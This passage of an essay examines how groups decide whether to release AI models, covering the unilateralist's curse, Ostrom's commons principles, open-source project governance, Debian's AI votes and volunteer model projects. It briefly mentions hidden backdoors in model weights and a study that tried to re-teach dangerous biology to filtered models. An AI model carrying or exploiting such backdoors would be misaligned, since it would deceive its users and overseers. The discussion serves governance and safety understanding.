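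Real people also have private reasons to publish. Suppose each of the five would gain enough personally to release the harmful model if they estimated its value above −0.5. The chance that at least one of them releases it then rises from 0.58 to about 0.84.

The people with access may not be typical, either. Someone who thinks models that find security holes are too dangerous to build will probably not spend a year building one. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for voting, because a vote limited to those capable of an action leaves out people who could have become capable but decided against it.

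### Asking people to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to follow it, starting with sharing information until people agree. This is difficult with model weights, because members have to test a model to judge it. If the group gives twenty testers a copy each, any of them can release the model, so *N* rises to twenty. The group can reduce the problem by keeping the file on one machine and letting testers send it questions, but someone has to run that machine.

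People can also correct their estimates without talking to anyone. A careful bidder at an auction bids less than her best guess, because she knows that if she wins, everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, someone about to release a model can ask what it would mean to be the only person who thinks this is a good idea. In one version of the mathematical model, where good and bad actions are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four people, this rule cuts the chance of releasing the harmful model from about 0.50 to 0.09, and the model with a value of +1 is still released with a probability of 0.94. Among beneficial models, the rule mainly holds back those that are only slightly beneficial. One worth +0.5 would be released about 77 per cent of the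 time instead of 99.

This correction relies on other people's silence being informative. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the losing bidders at an auction may include everyone else interested in the item, which would be strong evidence that the winner has overpaid. Similarly, if nine competent people have had a model for months and none has published it, the tenth should probably count that as evidence against publishing. But some of the nine may never have tested the model, and others may have been waiting for someone else to go first. If all nine are holding back because they know about the curse, their silence is even weaker evidence, since some of them may privately think the release would be good.

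The last approach lets people keep their own opinions as long as they defer to the group in what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, although it would depend heavily on one person's judgment. They suggest that people defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. Each of these requires compliance from the people who most want to act, so obeying a vote is itself a weakest-link good. Suppose five people vote on the harmful model, but one of them will publish it anyway if she thinks it is good. The chance of release rises from 0.03 to about 0.17, slightly more than if one person had decided alone.

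Groups do sometimes manage to hold back. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines. The pause lasted only months and was due to end with a meeting, and, unlike withholding a model, it didn't require anyone to guard a file. A group with a finished model could also set a date to reconsider, which would give those who disagree a reason to wait.

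### Is restraint worth having?

All this assumes that a mistaken release is the error to worry about. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle uncertain support, because dissidents and eccentrics who ignored everyone else have done much good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle.

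Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies were often too deferential, so some excess of independent action may have helped correct for that. Modern science rewards originality and may no longer need this correction. Open-source AI communities probably need it even less, since publishing is already their custom. But if a company or funder pressed a project to keep quiet about something the public ought to know, such as a serious flaw in a widely used model, a member who defied the group would be doing a service.

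If a group gives every member a veto to prevent rash releases, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. In the last row of the table, where all five must agree to a release, the beneficial model stays private more often than not.

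Another objection is that one more release may change very little. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If attackers can already download something just as capable, withholding a new model protects almost nobody. Kapoor and colleagues defended judging releases by their marginal risk in a 2024 position paper on open models. According to Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that there was little evidence of added risk for the most commonly mentioned kinds of misuse. That judgment applied to the models of the time, and each stronger model needs a new comparison.

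The reasoning is sound for a model that closely resembles one already in circulation. Releasing such a model by mistake does little added harm, so the curse matters less. But another release also brings fewer benefits when people already have a good substitute, so a small marginal risk isn't by itself a reason to publish. The argument also doesn't justify being the first to publish a new and dangerous ability. And if ten successive releases each improve slightly on the last, each may look harmless, although the total increase in capability is large.

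Marginal risk becomes harder to judge when several groups have similar unpublished models. Each may reason that another will publish within months, so its own release would only bring the harm forward slightly. If they all act on this reasoning, they all publish, and their predictions about each other come true. Varian's model shows how this can happen. With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful member, so a group can settle at any level of care from none up to the most its least motivated member would choose. Varian thinks the highest of these levels is the natural one to expect because everyone prefers it. But groups that have never met and can't check on one another have little reason to count on it.

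### Lessons from fisheries and forests

Some communities restrain themselves for generations without a central authority. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets all the benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found many groups that had avoided this by making their own rules. In 1990 she set out eight design principles that such lasting institutions tend to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found the principles well supported.

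Researchers have begun to apply Ostrom's principles to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats them as ways to reduce destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiment. Garrido-Merchán argues that communities could govern data, computing power and model weights as commons, meaning shared resources that a defined community manages under its own rules. One difficulty is that copying a file, unlike catching a fish, leaves no less for anyone else. Garrido-Merchán answers that the work of storing, documenting and maintaining a model is scarce even if the file isn't. That is a good reason to apply Ostrom's principles to a project's official version. However, a group that wants to withhold a model depends on secrecy, which is lost as soon as one person leaks the model.

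Ostrom's first principle is that the resource and the people entitled to use it should be clearly defined. A project can list who may change its official version and who has the unreleased weights, but the second list is accurate only until someone shares a copy. After publication, nobody knows who has the weights. Her second principle is that rules should suit local conditions and relate what people take to what they contribute. Maintainers can apply it by giving more responsibility to people who have done good work. But anyone with a copy of the weights can use it indefinitely without contributing, and the limits on season and quantity that protect a fishery don't help here because using the weights doesn't deplete them.

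Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules have a say in changing them. That is realistic when a project is choosing a programming language. But a dangerous model also affects the people whom attackers might harm with it, and hardly any of them belong to the project. Giving them a vote might be fairer, but it wouldn't stop a dissenter who has a copy of the model from releasing it.

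Monitoring, the fourth principle, is easy for an official version because the project's records show who changed what, but nobody can see what a member does with a file on a private computer. Garrido-Merchán rates open-weight collaborations as strong on monitoring, but is referring to tools such as model cards, which describe a model's training, intended use and limitations. Outsiders can use these tools to check on the developers, but they don't show what people do with their copies.

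The fifth principle, graduated sanctions, fits model weights worst. Someone who takes too many fish can get a small penalty and keep fishing, because one night's catch doesn't exhaust the stock. Maintainers can similarly warn a contributor who breaks the rules and remove them only if they continue. But no penalty can undo a leak, and a mild one is unlikely to deter someone convinced that releasing the weights is right. Garrido-Merchán counts sanctions among the least developed parts of AI commons generally, with few options short of expulsion, but describes this assessment as a map, not a measurement.

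The sixth principle, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, may help even with unreleased weights. A member who expects a fair hearing next week has less reason to upload the file tonight. This works only while she is willing to wait, and once the file is public, settling the dispute can't make it private again. The seventh principle is that outside authorities respect the group's right to organise itself. Projects have that right where the law recognises foundations and cooperatives, but it gives them no power over strangers' copies. The eighth principle, for large systems, is that small groups govern themselves within bigger ones. Garrido-Merchán sees this in open-source software, where single projects sit within foundations and foundations work with standards bodies. None of these groups controls a copy on a private disk.

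Ostrom's principles fit shared computers better than a model file. A processor that is busy with one job can't do another, and Garrido-Merchán, following earlier work on the governance of computing power, describes computing power as something people can detect, measure and deny to others. A community that shares a cluster can set quotas, see who exceeds them and begin with a warning. It can also refuse to run a training job. Before a large model exists, the people who want it need many others to contribute, and a few refusals may be enough to stop them. After training, the people who want to keep the model private need everyone with a copy to cooperate. Members who want a binding decision about a dangerous model therefore have a much better chance of getting one before the community trains it.

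## How do open-source projects decide things without a boss?

A community needs a decision procedure if it hopes to make choices about a model before training it. Volunteer software projects have used such procedures since the 1990s, and several have written them down. Some projects hardly vote, while others have a constitution, a quorum and yearly elections.

### Silence, vetoes and humming

The Apache Software Foundation is a non-profit that supports hundreds of software projects, each with its own committee of volunteers. It tells newcomers that project members don't like to vote and that they make most decisions by building consensus, often through "lazy consensus", in which silence counts as agreement. For example, a contributor might write that she has a patch for a bug and will apply it in three days if nobody objects. The project doesn't have to wait for hundreds of replies, but anyone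 who disagrees has to speak up.

When a change to the code goes to a vote, the Apache Software Foundation's rules normally require three votes in favour and none against. A vote against is a veto, which nobody can override, but it is valid only if the person casting it gives a technical reason, for example that the change opens a security hole. Only committee members have binding votes, though others can vote to show what they think.

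A single committee member can veto a change to the code but not a release. A release needs at least three binding votes in favour and more binding votes for than against. If somebody finds a serious problem, the project will generally cancel the vote, but in most cases the volunteer managing the release makes the final decision.

The Apache Software Foundation approves releases by majority vote and allows no veto. This makes sense for Apache because its code is already public before the vote, which certifies a version as official, so a veto would keep nothing secret. If an AI model project copied the rule, a majority could irreversibly release a model over a minority's objections. Apache's rule for new projects may be a better precedent. They must hold their own vote on a release and then get approval from a second committee, whose vote is binding.

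The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list and take part, so there is no fixed group of voters. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF is not supposed to decide by majority rule. In a meeting, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly how strong each side is without producing a count. The chair is looking for rough consensus, which means that the group has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all.

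Under rough consensus, the reasons for an objection matter more than the number of people who raise it. Resnick argues that a group might not have rough consensus with 100 people for and five against, but might have it with five for and 100 against. If the five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has answered, the group still has to address it. If 100 people arrive to repeat an objection that the group has already dealt with, the chair can go ahead without their agreement. This is a useful defence in any community where one person can recruit a crowd or open many accounts.

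It also gives the chair a lot of discretion, although participants can appeal. Resnick complains that participants treat a hum as a vote that should have ended the discussion, and that many chairs have little experience of leading large volunteer groups. Some people leave convinced that "consensus" has produced a bad compromise to satisfy everybody's pet peeve. A dispute about releasing a model would depend even more on the chair's judgment, because engineers can often test whether a protocol fails on a slow connection but may have no test that shows a model is safe.

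### A constitution and a ranked ballot

Debian is a free operating system made by volunteers, who adopted a constitution in 1998. They elect a leader every year, and the leader appoints delegates to do particular jobs. Under the constitution's first version, delegates can refuse or expel members, but the developers can override them, recall the leader, or amend the constitution through a general resolution, which is a vote of all the developers. Amendments need a majority of three to one.

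Debian developers vote by ranking the options on a ballot, which always include a default, now "None of the above" and formerly "Further discussion". The project's current constitution sets the quorum at 3*Q*, where *Q* is half the square root of the number of developers. *The Debian Voting System* explains that the quorum applies to each option separately, so an option is dropped if fewer than 3*Q* voters rank it above the default. An option is also dropped if it doesn't beat the default by the required majority, usually a simple one. The remaining options are then compared in pairs, and an option that beats all the others wins.

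A hypothetical model project with 64 members uses these rules. Its quorum is 12, which is three times half the square root of 64. Thirty members vote on whether to release their model, release it behind a gate (users must identify themselves or accept terms), withhold it, or discuss it further.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Release | Gate | Further discussion | Withhold |
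| 11 | Withhold | Gate | Further discussion | Release |
| 6 | Gate | Withhold | Further discussion | Release |

Release has the most first choices and would win if people could vote for only one option. But 17 of the 30 voters prefer further discussion to release, so release drops out. Withholding beats further discussion by 17 to 13, and everybody prefers the gate to further discussion. The gate then beats withholding by 19 to 11 and wins, although only six people ranked it first.

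Members can try to manipulate this. The 13 supporters of release and the 11 supporters of withholding might all rank the gate below further discussion, hoping to eliminate it. Only six people would then rank the gate above further discussion, so it would drop out. Withholding would still beat further discussion by 17 to 13, so it would win, and the supporters of release would have helped to bring about the result they like least. Rankings can also run in a circle, with each option losing to another. Debian's rules then set aside the weakest defeats until there is a winner.

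### Replacing a founder

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the final say over it as "benevolent dictator for life" until July 2018, when he stepped down after a bitter argument about a small addition to the language. He named no successor, so the core developers had to agree on a system of governance before choosing new leaders. They wrote rival proposals and ranked them. Python's published results (2018) show that 62 of the 94 eligible developers voted and that a proposal for a steering council beat every alternative.

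*PEP 13* (2018), the document that sets out Python's governance system, gives a five-member council broad authority, "which they seek to exercise as rarely as possible". *An update on Python's governance* describes the council's power as absolute, except that it can't influence how its own members are elected. Core team members elect a new council after each major release of the language, so the people who do the work can replace those in charge. Python's election rules let each core team member vote for up to five candidates. Changing the governance system takes a two-thirds vote of the core team.

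### Why the losing side complies

Debian's constitution requires little of people who lose a vote. Nobody has to work for the project, so a developer who dislikes a decision can refuse to carry it out, but must not actively work against it. Anyone can also leave at any time by saying so publicly.

Open-source projects enforce their decisions mainly by controlling the official version. A Debian developer signs each package with a personal cryptographic key, and the archive accepts it only if that key is on the project's list. Users' computers then check a signature on the archive before they install anything. A dissenter can build a forbidden package, but she can't distribute it through Debian. Projects also own their names, so a dissenter who starts a rival version has to call it something else and persuade people to trust it. She may also lose the respect of people whose opinion she values,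 and perhaps a reputation that helps her get paid work.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could easily leave. Open-source developers have an unusually strong form of exit because, unlike employees who resign, they can take a complete copy of the project with them by forking it.

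In December 2014, contributors to Node.js, a popular tool for running programs on servers, became frustrated with the company that controlled it and forked it as io.js. Many of the most active developers joined the fork. The two projects reunited the next year under a new foundation that gave contributors much more say. Maintainers of other projects can learn from this split, and those who expect a fork have a good reason to compromise.

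Forks don't always have this effect. Debian decided in 2014 to adopt systemd, a new program for starting the computer and managing its services, and some opponents left to make a version without it called Devuan. Devuan still exists, but Debian kept systemd and most Debian developers stayed. The threat of a fork protects a minority only if enough people would follow, and rebuilding servers, security updates and a user base takes a lot of work and money.

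Exit can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman pointed out that those who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics. In *Debian and the sirens*, the former developer joey (2026) describes leaving Debian twelve years earlier because a long series of individually reasonable decisions had made it too slow to change. He still has opinions about the project's direction, but he has no vote on it.

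Members' ability to leave therefore limits what a majority can demand. A vote can change which packages Debian distributes, since the losers would have to build a new operating system to escape the result, but members would leave if a vote required them all to work ten hours a week. If the vote is to keep a model private, a member can leave with the weights and publish them without needing anyone to join her, so she avoids most of the difficulties that discourage forks.

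### Who has power when nobody is in charge

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), the political scientist and activist Jo Freeman doubted that a group could do without structure. She was writing about the American women's liberation movement, in which many groups had rejected formal leaders. In her account, friends who talked outside meetings made the decisions, and others couldn't challenge them because nobody officially held power. She recommended explicit rules, with tasks delegated openly, posts rotated and information shared. She drew on her own experience of the movement, so she couldn't say how common the problem was, but it is easy to recognise in open-source projects. In *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), a Debian developer, Branden, complained that too many significant decisions were made in chat channels and at conferences, where nobody kept a record.

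Software can give one person power even if the members never agreed to it. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, calls this "implicit feudalism" in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* (2022). Whoever starts a mailing list, chat server or online group usually gets complete control of it by default and can remove anyone else, but the members can't remove the founder. Schneider traces this design from the bulletin boards of the 1980s to modern social media. His argument is historical and doesn't measure how often founders abuse their position. Founders can also give up that position, as Python's did. But a community that wants elections usually has to add them itself, because its tools don't provide them.

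Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested for oligarchy more systematically in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). The sociologist Robert Michels had claimed a century earlier that democratic organisations come under the control of a small leadership as they grow. Shaw and Hill used the complete editing records of 683 wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators also did more of the editing on pages about how to run the wiki, and undid more of the work by experienced contributors who weren't administrators.

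These results are strong evidence against the idea that open participation keeps power evenly spread. They don't show that growth caused the change, since a mature wiki may need fewer new administrators and attract more edits that should be undone. Most of these wikis also had nothing like Debian's constitution, so the study can't show whether elections and recall votes would have helped.

Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro studied Debian in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007). They followed the project from its founding in 1993 to 2006, using its records, interviews and a statistical analysis of who became leaders. Members came to accept formal authority but set democratic limits on it, and they kept revising their view of what a leader should do. At first they mainly valued technical skill, and later they also wanted leaders who could build the organisation.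 Debian's history shows that a large volunteer community can restrain its leaders, but it is only one project, and one that survived, so it may not be typical.

The formal rules also leave plenty of inequality. Apache describes everyone in its projects as equal, but only committee members have binding votes, and they choose new committee members themselves. In its newer projects, they do this on a private mailing list. Debian's delegates can expel people. These projects are better described as hierarchies with narrow powers, in which members can, to varying degrees, remove the people at the top.

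### Defining open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative had a different problem when defining open-source AI, because most of the people it hoped to influence weren't its members. It spent about two years on the text and held workshops. Volunteers examined four systems, including Llama 2 and BLOOM, to work out which components someone would need to use, study, modify and share them. The Initiative turned their answers into successive drafts. Anyone could comment, but its board made the decision and approved version 1.0 in October 2024.

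Critics rejected the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI for opposing reasons. Meta, whose Llama models didn't meet it, disputed that there could be a single definition. The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, both non-profits, thought it too weak on training data. Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy and Richard Fontana, a lawyer who had once served on the Initiative's board, ran for the board in 2025 on a platform of reform. The Initiative disqualified both because they hadn't signed its board agreement in the form it required. It may have been following its own rules, but critics who had failed to change the definition now had a grievance about the election too.

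In 2026 the Initiative was still arguing that open weights aren't enough, and the releases in Mozilla's survey still didn't meet its definition. The board can decide which systems it will call open source, but it has no trademark on the phrase and can't stop a company from using it. Its earlier definition of open-source software had no trademark behind it either, and it succeeded largely because developers and companies found it useful to agree, which they haven't done on AI.

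### Debian's undecided question

Debian has more control over the outcome because it decides what goes into its own archive. Its Free Software Guidelines, on which the Open Source Initiative based its original definition of open-source software, determine what can enter the main section. In October 2024 developers were already arguing about who should apply them to AI. The archive team checks new packages and normally interprets the guidelines. But one developer wrote in *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) that accepting models without training data went beyond interpretation, because such models were clearly incompatible with the guidelines.

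Mo Zhou, another developer, tried to settle the matter by a vote. Eight developers sponsored Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models, which opened for discussion on 21 April. It would have declared that a model released without its original training data or program doesn't meet the guidelines, whatever its licence. The main archive would have excluded such models, but the proposal left open whether they could go in a separate section for non-free material.

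The main argument for the proposal was that training data is a model's source code, the same argument Schneier made against the Initiative's definition. Zhou added a security argument, that someone can hide a backdoor in a neural network and a maintainer who has only its numerical weights may be unable to find and remove it. He planned to demonstrate this on a Raspberry Pi, a small and very cheap computer.

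Opponents replied that users would download the models anyway, often automatically, so the ban would make extra work for maintainers without protecting anyone. People who only want to fine-tune a model can also do that without the data. According to the proposal's own appendix, almost no useful model could enter the main archive under the rule, and volunteers can't easily train a large model, whereas individuals in the early days of free software could write the programs they wanted.

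On 8 May 2025 Zhou withdrew the proposal in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), writing that the community was underprepared to vote. Nobody had finished a rival option with enough support, which would have made the result less convincing, and he wanted to scan the archive for packages the rule would affect. Hartman then dropped a competing text that lacked enough sponsors in *Withdrawing my option* (2025), to make an accidental vote less likely. Only the default option remained, so the resolution lapsed. Debian lists it as withdrawn, and the project does not appear to have voted on the question since.

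Debian therefore hasn't decided whether these models count as free software. But maintainers still submit packages, and the archive team has to accept or reject them. Postponing a decision like this leaves the power to make it with that team, where some developers didn't think it belonged. The delay had a benefit, since developers might otherwise have adopted a rule without knowing what it would remove. It also shows how much the procedure depends on people preparing alternatives in their spare time.

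### Debian's vote on AI assistance

In August 2026 Debian voted on a separate AI question, whether contributors may use language models in their own work. A debate earlier that year had ended without a vote. This time developers proposed eight options, from writing a ban into the project's founding Social Contract to allowing use with few conditions. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records 1,045 eligible developers, a quorum of about 48.5, and at least 409 ballots.

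The ban needed three times as many votes as the default because it would have amended a founding document. It got 144 votes to the default's 257. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, leaves contributors responsible for what they submit, and encourages but does not require them to disclose AI assistance. It beat every other option head-to-head. Its narrowest win was 203 to 148, against an option that allowed AI with stricter conditions.

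Putting all the options on one ballot mattered. A rule excluding AI-generated material from direct contributions also beat "None of the above", by 213 to 192. In a yes-or-no vote on that rule alone, developers with the same preferences would have adopted it. But they preferred the winning option to that rule by 251 to 139. With a single yes-or-no vote, whoever chose the question could have decided whether Debian restricted AI.

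Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, describes how a developer who would make AI disappear if he could thought about his vote. He weighed the political statement he wanted to make against the risk of dividing the project and discouraging newcomers. He attributed Debian's strength to its members' willingness to look for a solution that the majority can accept. If enough voters think this way, a minority can influence the result even when its preferred option loses.

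Some people still left. Clubic's *Debian autorise l'IA dans son code Linux* (2026) reports that Antoine Le Gonidec, who had sponsored four of the more restrictive options, withdrew from the project, and that another contributor said he was no longer interested in anything from Debian. Their departure fits Hirschman's warning, because Debian will have fewer committed critics of AI the next time it votes on the technology.

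A ban would have been hard to enforce. Its sponsors acknowledged this, calling it a statement of intent and trusting members to follow it in good faith. A maintainer can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a patch, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026) points out. Debian controls its archive, so it can refuse a package that breaks a visible rule, but it has little power over what members do on their own computers.

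The resolution's one firm rule about secrecy is that members must not give third-party AI services confidential material, such as details of undisclosed security bugs, without explicit authorisation. Debian's security team already handles such details under embargo, so the project asks its members to keep dangerous information private. But an embargo normally lasts only until a fix is ready, and everyone involved expects to publish the details eventually.

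## Who decides in projects that build open models?

Volunteers have built large language models from scratch, sometimes in groups of more than a thousand. In each case some organisation had to obtain the computers, and it has usually had more say over the finished model than the volunteers did. Training such a model takes hundreds of expensive processors for weeks, and whoever supplies them can refuse, whereas Debian's volunteers can build a package on a laptop without asking anyone.

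### Fourteen projects

Much of the evidence comes from *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that make open language models. The researchers took the text models on Hugging Face that other people had adapted more than 100 times and kept the 250 with the most downloads in the previous month. Five of the 14 organisations came from this list, including Meta and the research institute Ai2. The list contained no community-driven projects, so the researchers added nine organisations they knew about, including most of the volunteer groups in the study.

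The study therefore can't show how common volunteer projects are, although a search for popular models found none. The researchers spoke to developers but not to ordinary contributors, who might have described the decisions differently. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects.

Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five organisational models. A single company may run the project, as Meta does with Llama, or a research institute may run it alone or with other institutes. The other two are grassroots models, in which volunteers do much of the work and either a non-profit or a company sponsors the project.

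Outsiders take part much less before a model's release than after it. Many developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. An interviewee from Ai2 said informal chats were easy to arrange, but his team had to plan any real collaboration before the work started, because collaborating would change the experiments. Training also takes skills that few people have. After release, anyone can fine-tune the model, test it or report its faults, and thousands do. An interviewee from Meta counted about 60,000 altered and re-uploaded versions of Llama.

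Linåker and colleagues conclude that openness varies more between the stages of a single project than between projects. Most outsiders arrive after a small team has already decided to release the model, too late to influence that decision.

### BigScience

BigScience, the collaboration that trained BLOOM, went further than most in involving people early. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two French organisations, GENCI and IDRIS, which are responsible for the public supercomputer Jean Zay. They soon decided to train a language model with around 100 billion parameters, and the project applied for computing time. The model's main paper, *BLOOM* (2022), describes public release as the collaboration's goal.

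The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people and then opened the project to anyone. More than 1,200 people registered, and the contributors came from over 250 organisations. Many probably did little, since only 308 people appear on a map of participants with at least one traceable contribution. Participants formed working groups on topics such as data, model design, testing and law, and the number of groups grew from 10 to 30. The project aimed to decide by consensus, so before going ahead, a group was supposed to deal with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Members adopted an ethical charter through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long discussions but left less room to argue about individual points.

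However, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions in BigScience, according to Linåker and colleagues. They report that between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Discussions took place mostly on the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, where the volunteers were guests.

Several parties could have stopped BLOOM's release at different stages. The French computing bodies could have withdrawn the machines before training finished. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer could have ruled against publishing the finished model. A working group that thought the model dangerous could have objected, and the consensus rule obliged others to answer, but the group could not have stopped Hugging Face if it found the answer unconvincing. Individual volunteers could have stopped working,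 which would have hurt the project early on but made little difference at the end.

Hugging Face's power to withhold the model also had limits, and its final say was most effective when the volunteers already wanted what it decided. France had granted the computing time to a project that promised openness, so keeping the weights private would have broken the terms on which everyone joined. Some volunteers might have felt entitled to defy such a decision. One working group used the supercomputer directly, and any member who could copy the finished file could also have leaked it.

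### BigCode

A BigScience organiser told Linåker and colleagues that a successor project, BigCode, had learned from what went wrong, partly by having more direction from the start. Hugging Face and ServiceNow, a business software company, led BigCode, which trained models to write computer code. The best known of these models is StarCoder.

Unusually, the BigCode project published a description of how it made decisions. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) lists a steering committee led by one person from each of the project's two companies, and a core team from the same companies. Members were meant to settle questions in their working groups. If they couldn't, the question went to the group's leader, and then to the steering committee, which could break a tie as a last resort. Anyone in the project could propose a new working group, but the committee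 had to approve it.

By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants in 62 countries. It expected applicants to have a professional research background, so it was less open than a mailing list that anyone can join. Employees of the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that the volunteers put in at least as much time. But the companies had made the main decision, to train and release a code model, before they announced the project and volunteers joined.

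The governance card has no rule on who may stop a release. A member who wanted to stop StarCoder would presumably have raised it in a working group and, if the group was split, taken it to the steering committee. The two companies, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, also owned the computers. The project trained a small early model, SantaCoder, on ServiceNow's processors and StarCoder on Hugging Face's, although it had originally planned to use ServiceNow's for both. Because two clusters were available, neither company could be sure of ending the project by switching off its own.

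BigCode collected 102 terabytes of code but published only the 6.4 terabytes that it judged to have suitable licences, keeping the rest for the project's stewards. It also made a dataset for detecting names, passwords and other private information, which it shares only with researchers it approves. Programmers could ask for their own code to be left out of the training data, and 44 had done so when the StarCoder data was prepared. It was hard to remove every copy of their code, because other people may have copied it into their own projects.

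These restrictions show that a volunteer project with a steering committee can keep a file private. They were also easy to agree on, since few members would have wanted to publish strangers' passwords. A vote to withhold StarCoder itself would probably have been harder to agree on, because members had joined the project to build it.

### EleutherAI, SpeakLeash, Aya and Masakhane

At EleutherAI, which made Pythia, a core team makes the decisions about the two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them, though it invites suggestions. Members of EleutherAI's public chat server are free to start their own research projects there, with almost no central control.

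EleutherAI's core team can decide whether to publish a model in the group's name, but not what others do with its software. Researchers from the Canadian institute Mila and from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, won time on an American national supercomputer and used EleutherAI's training library there. Their work led to a family of models called RedPajama. They didn't need EleutherAI's approval to train anything, and they later contributed their improvements to the library. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have had to persuade the supercomputer's owners.

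SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, makes a family of models named Bielik. SpeakLeash's founders decide how to train the models, while members run other parts of the work. The public has also given more than 60,000 responses to a survey on offensive language. An interviewee from the foundation said that few experts in Poland could do the training and that involving 300 people in it would be inefficient. The founders are therefore the people who could stop a release, by not uploading the file. This would withhold relatively little, because Bielik builds on an open model from the French company Mistral, which anyone can already download.

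The Aya project had more than 3,000 contributors and aimed to cover 101 languages. Its sponsor was the non-profit research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Linåker and colleagues call Aya non-profit-sponsored in one place and company-sponsored in another, and both descriptions are fair. Contributors wrote questions and answers about the history, literature and food of their own countries, material that translation from English would have missed. The organisers sometimes held the same meeting in four time zones.

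Cohere could have stopped the release of the Aya models because its staff trained them. The contributors could have withheld their work, but this gave them power only until Cohere had the data. If most of the people working on a language had refused to write anything, the model would have been worse in that language, and Cohere couldn't easily have replaced them.

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, may be the least centralised of these groups. It has long depended on volunteers, and decided to hire a community manager because they kept leaving. Its members helped adapt Meta's Llama to 20 African languages. Linåker and colleagues describe how Masakhane finds advice and contributors, but not who approves its models. If each team decides for itself, neither the network nor a member outside the team can stop a release.

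Developers in the study said very little about safety, apart from copyright. Linåker and colleagues call this striking, given how capable open models have become. They asked about collaboration, motives and governance, so developers who worry about misuse may have had no occasion to mention it. Still, developers who had argued seriously about withholding their project's model would probably have mentioned this when describing how the project makes decisions.

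### Why EleutherAI publishes

EleutherAI publicly argued the case for releasing a large language model. It started in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but kept private. In 2021 Connor Leahy, one of the founders, explained the group's thinking in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He was worried about the dangers of advanced AI and thought that publishing would help, because researchers outside the big companies couldn't study how large models fail unless they could examine one directly. He also thought OpenAI had already done most of the harm, since the GPT-3 paper had revealed the valuable secret that making a model much larger worked so well, and anyone with enough money could act on it.

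The group's 2022 paper on its model GPT-NeoX-20B also argued that the companies pushing hardest to make models more capable would gain little from the release, because they already had better ones, while academics and independent researchers would gain a lot, because they had nothing comparable.

This was a reasonable case for those models, but it has two weaknesses as a general policy. Criminals without much money also had nothing comparable, so they gain from a release for the same reason that poor researchers do. The argument also works only while somebody else is ahead, as do arguments from marginal risk.

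EleutherAI's later work focuses more on science. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of models of different sizes with many snapshots saved during training, so that researchers could see how a model's behaviour develops. The EleutherAI developer in the 2025 interviews stressed datasets that people can use without legal risk, and said the group didn't want knowledge to "stay locked up".

In 2025 EleutherAI also worked with the British government's AI Security Institute on a way to make open weights safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that they removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The 6.9-billion-parameter models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short fragments of text). Filtering the data held up far better than safeguards that developers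 add at the end. But the models could use dangerous information if it was supplied with the question, for example by a search tool.

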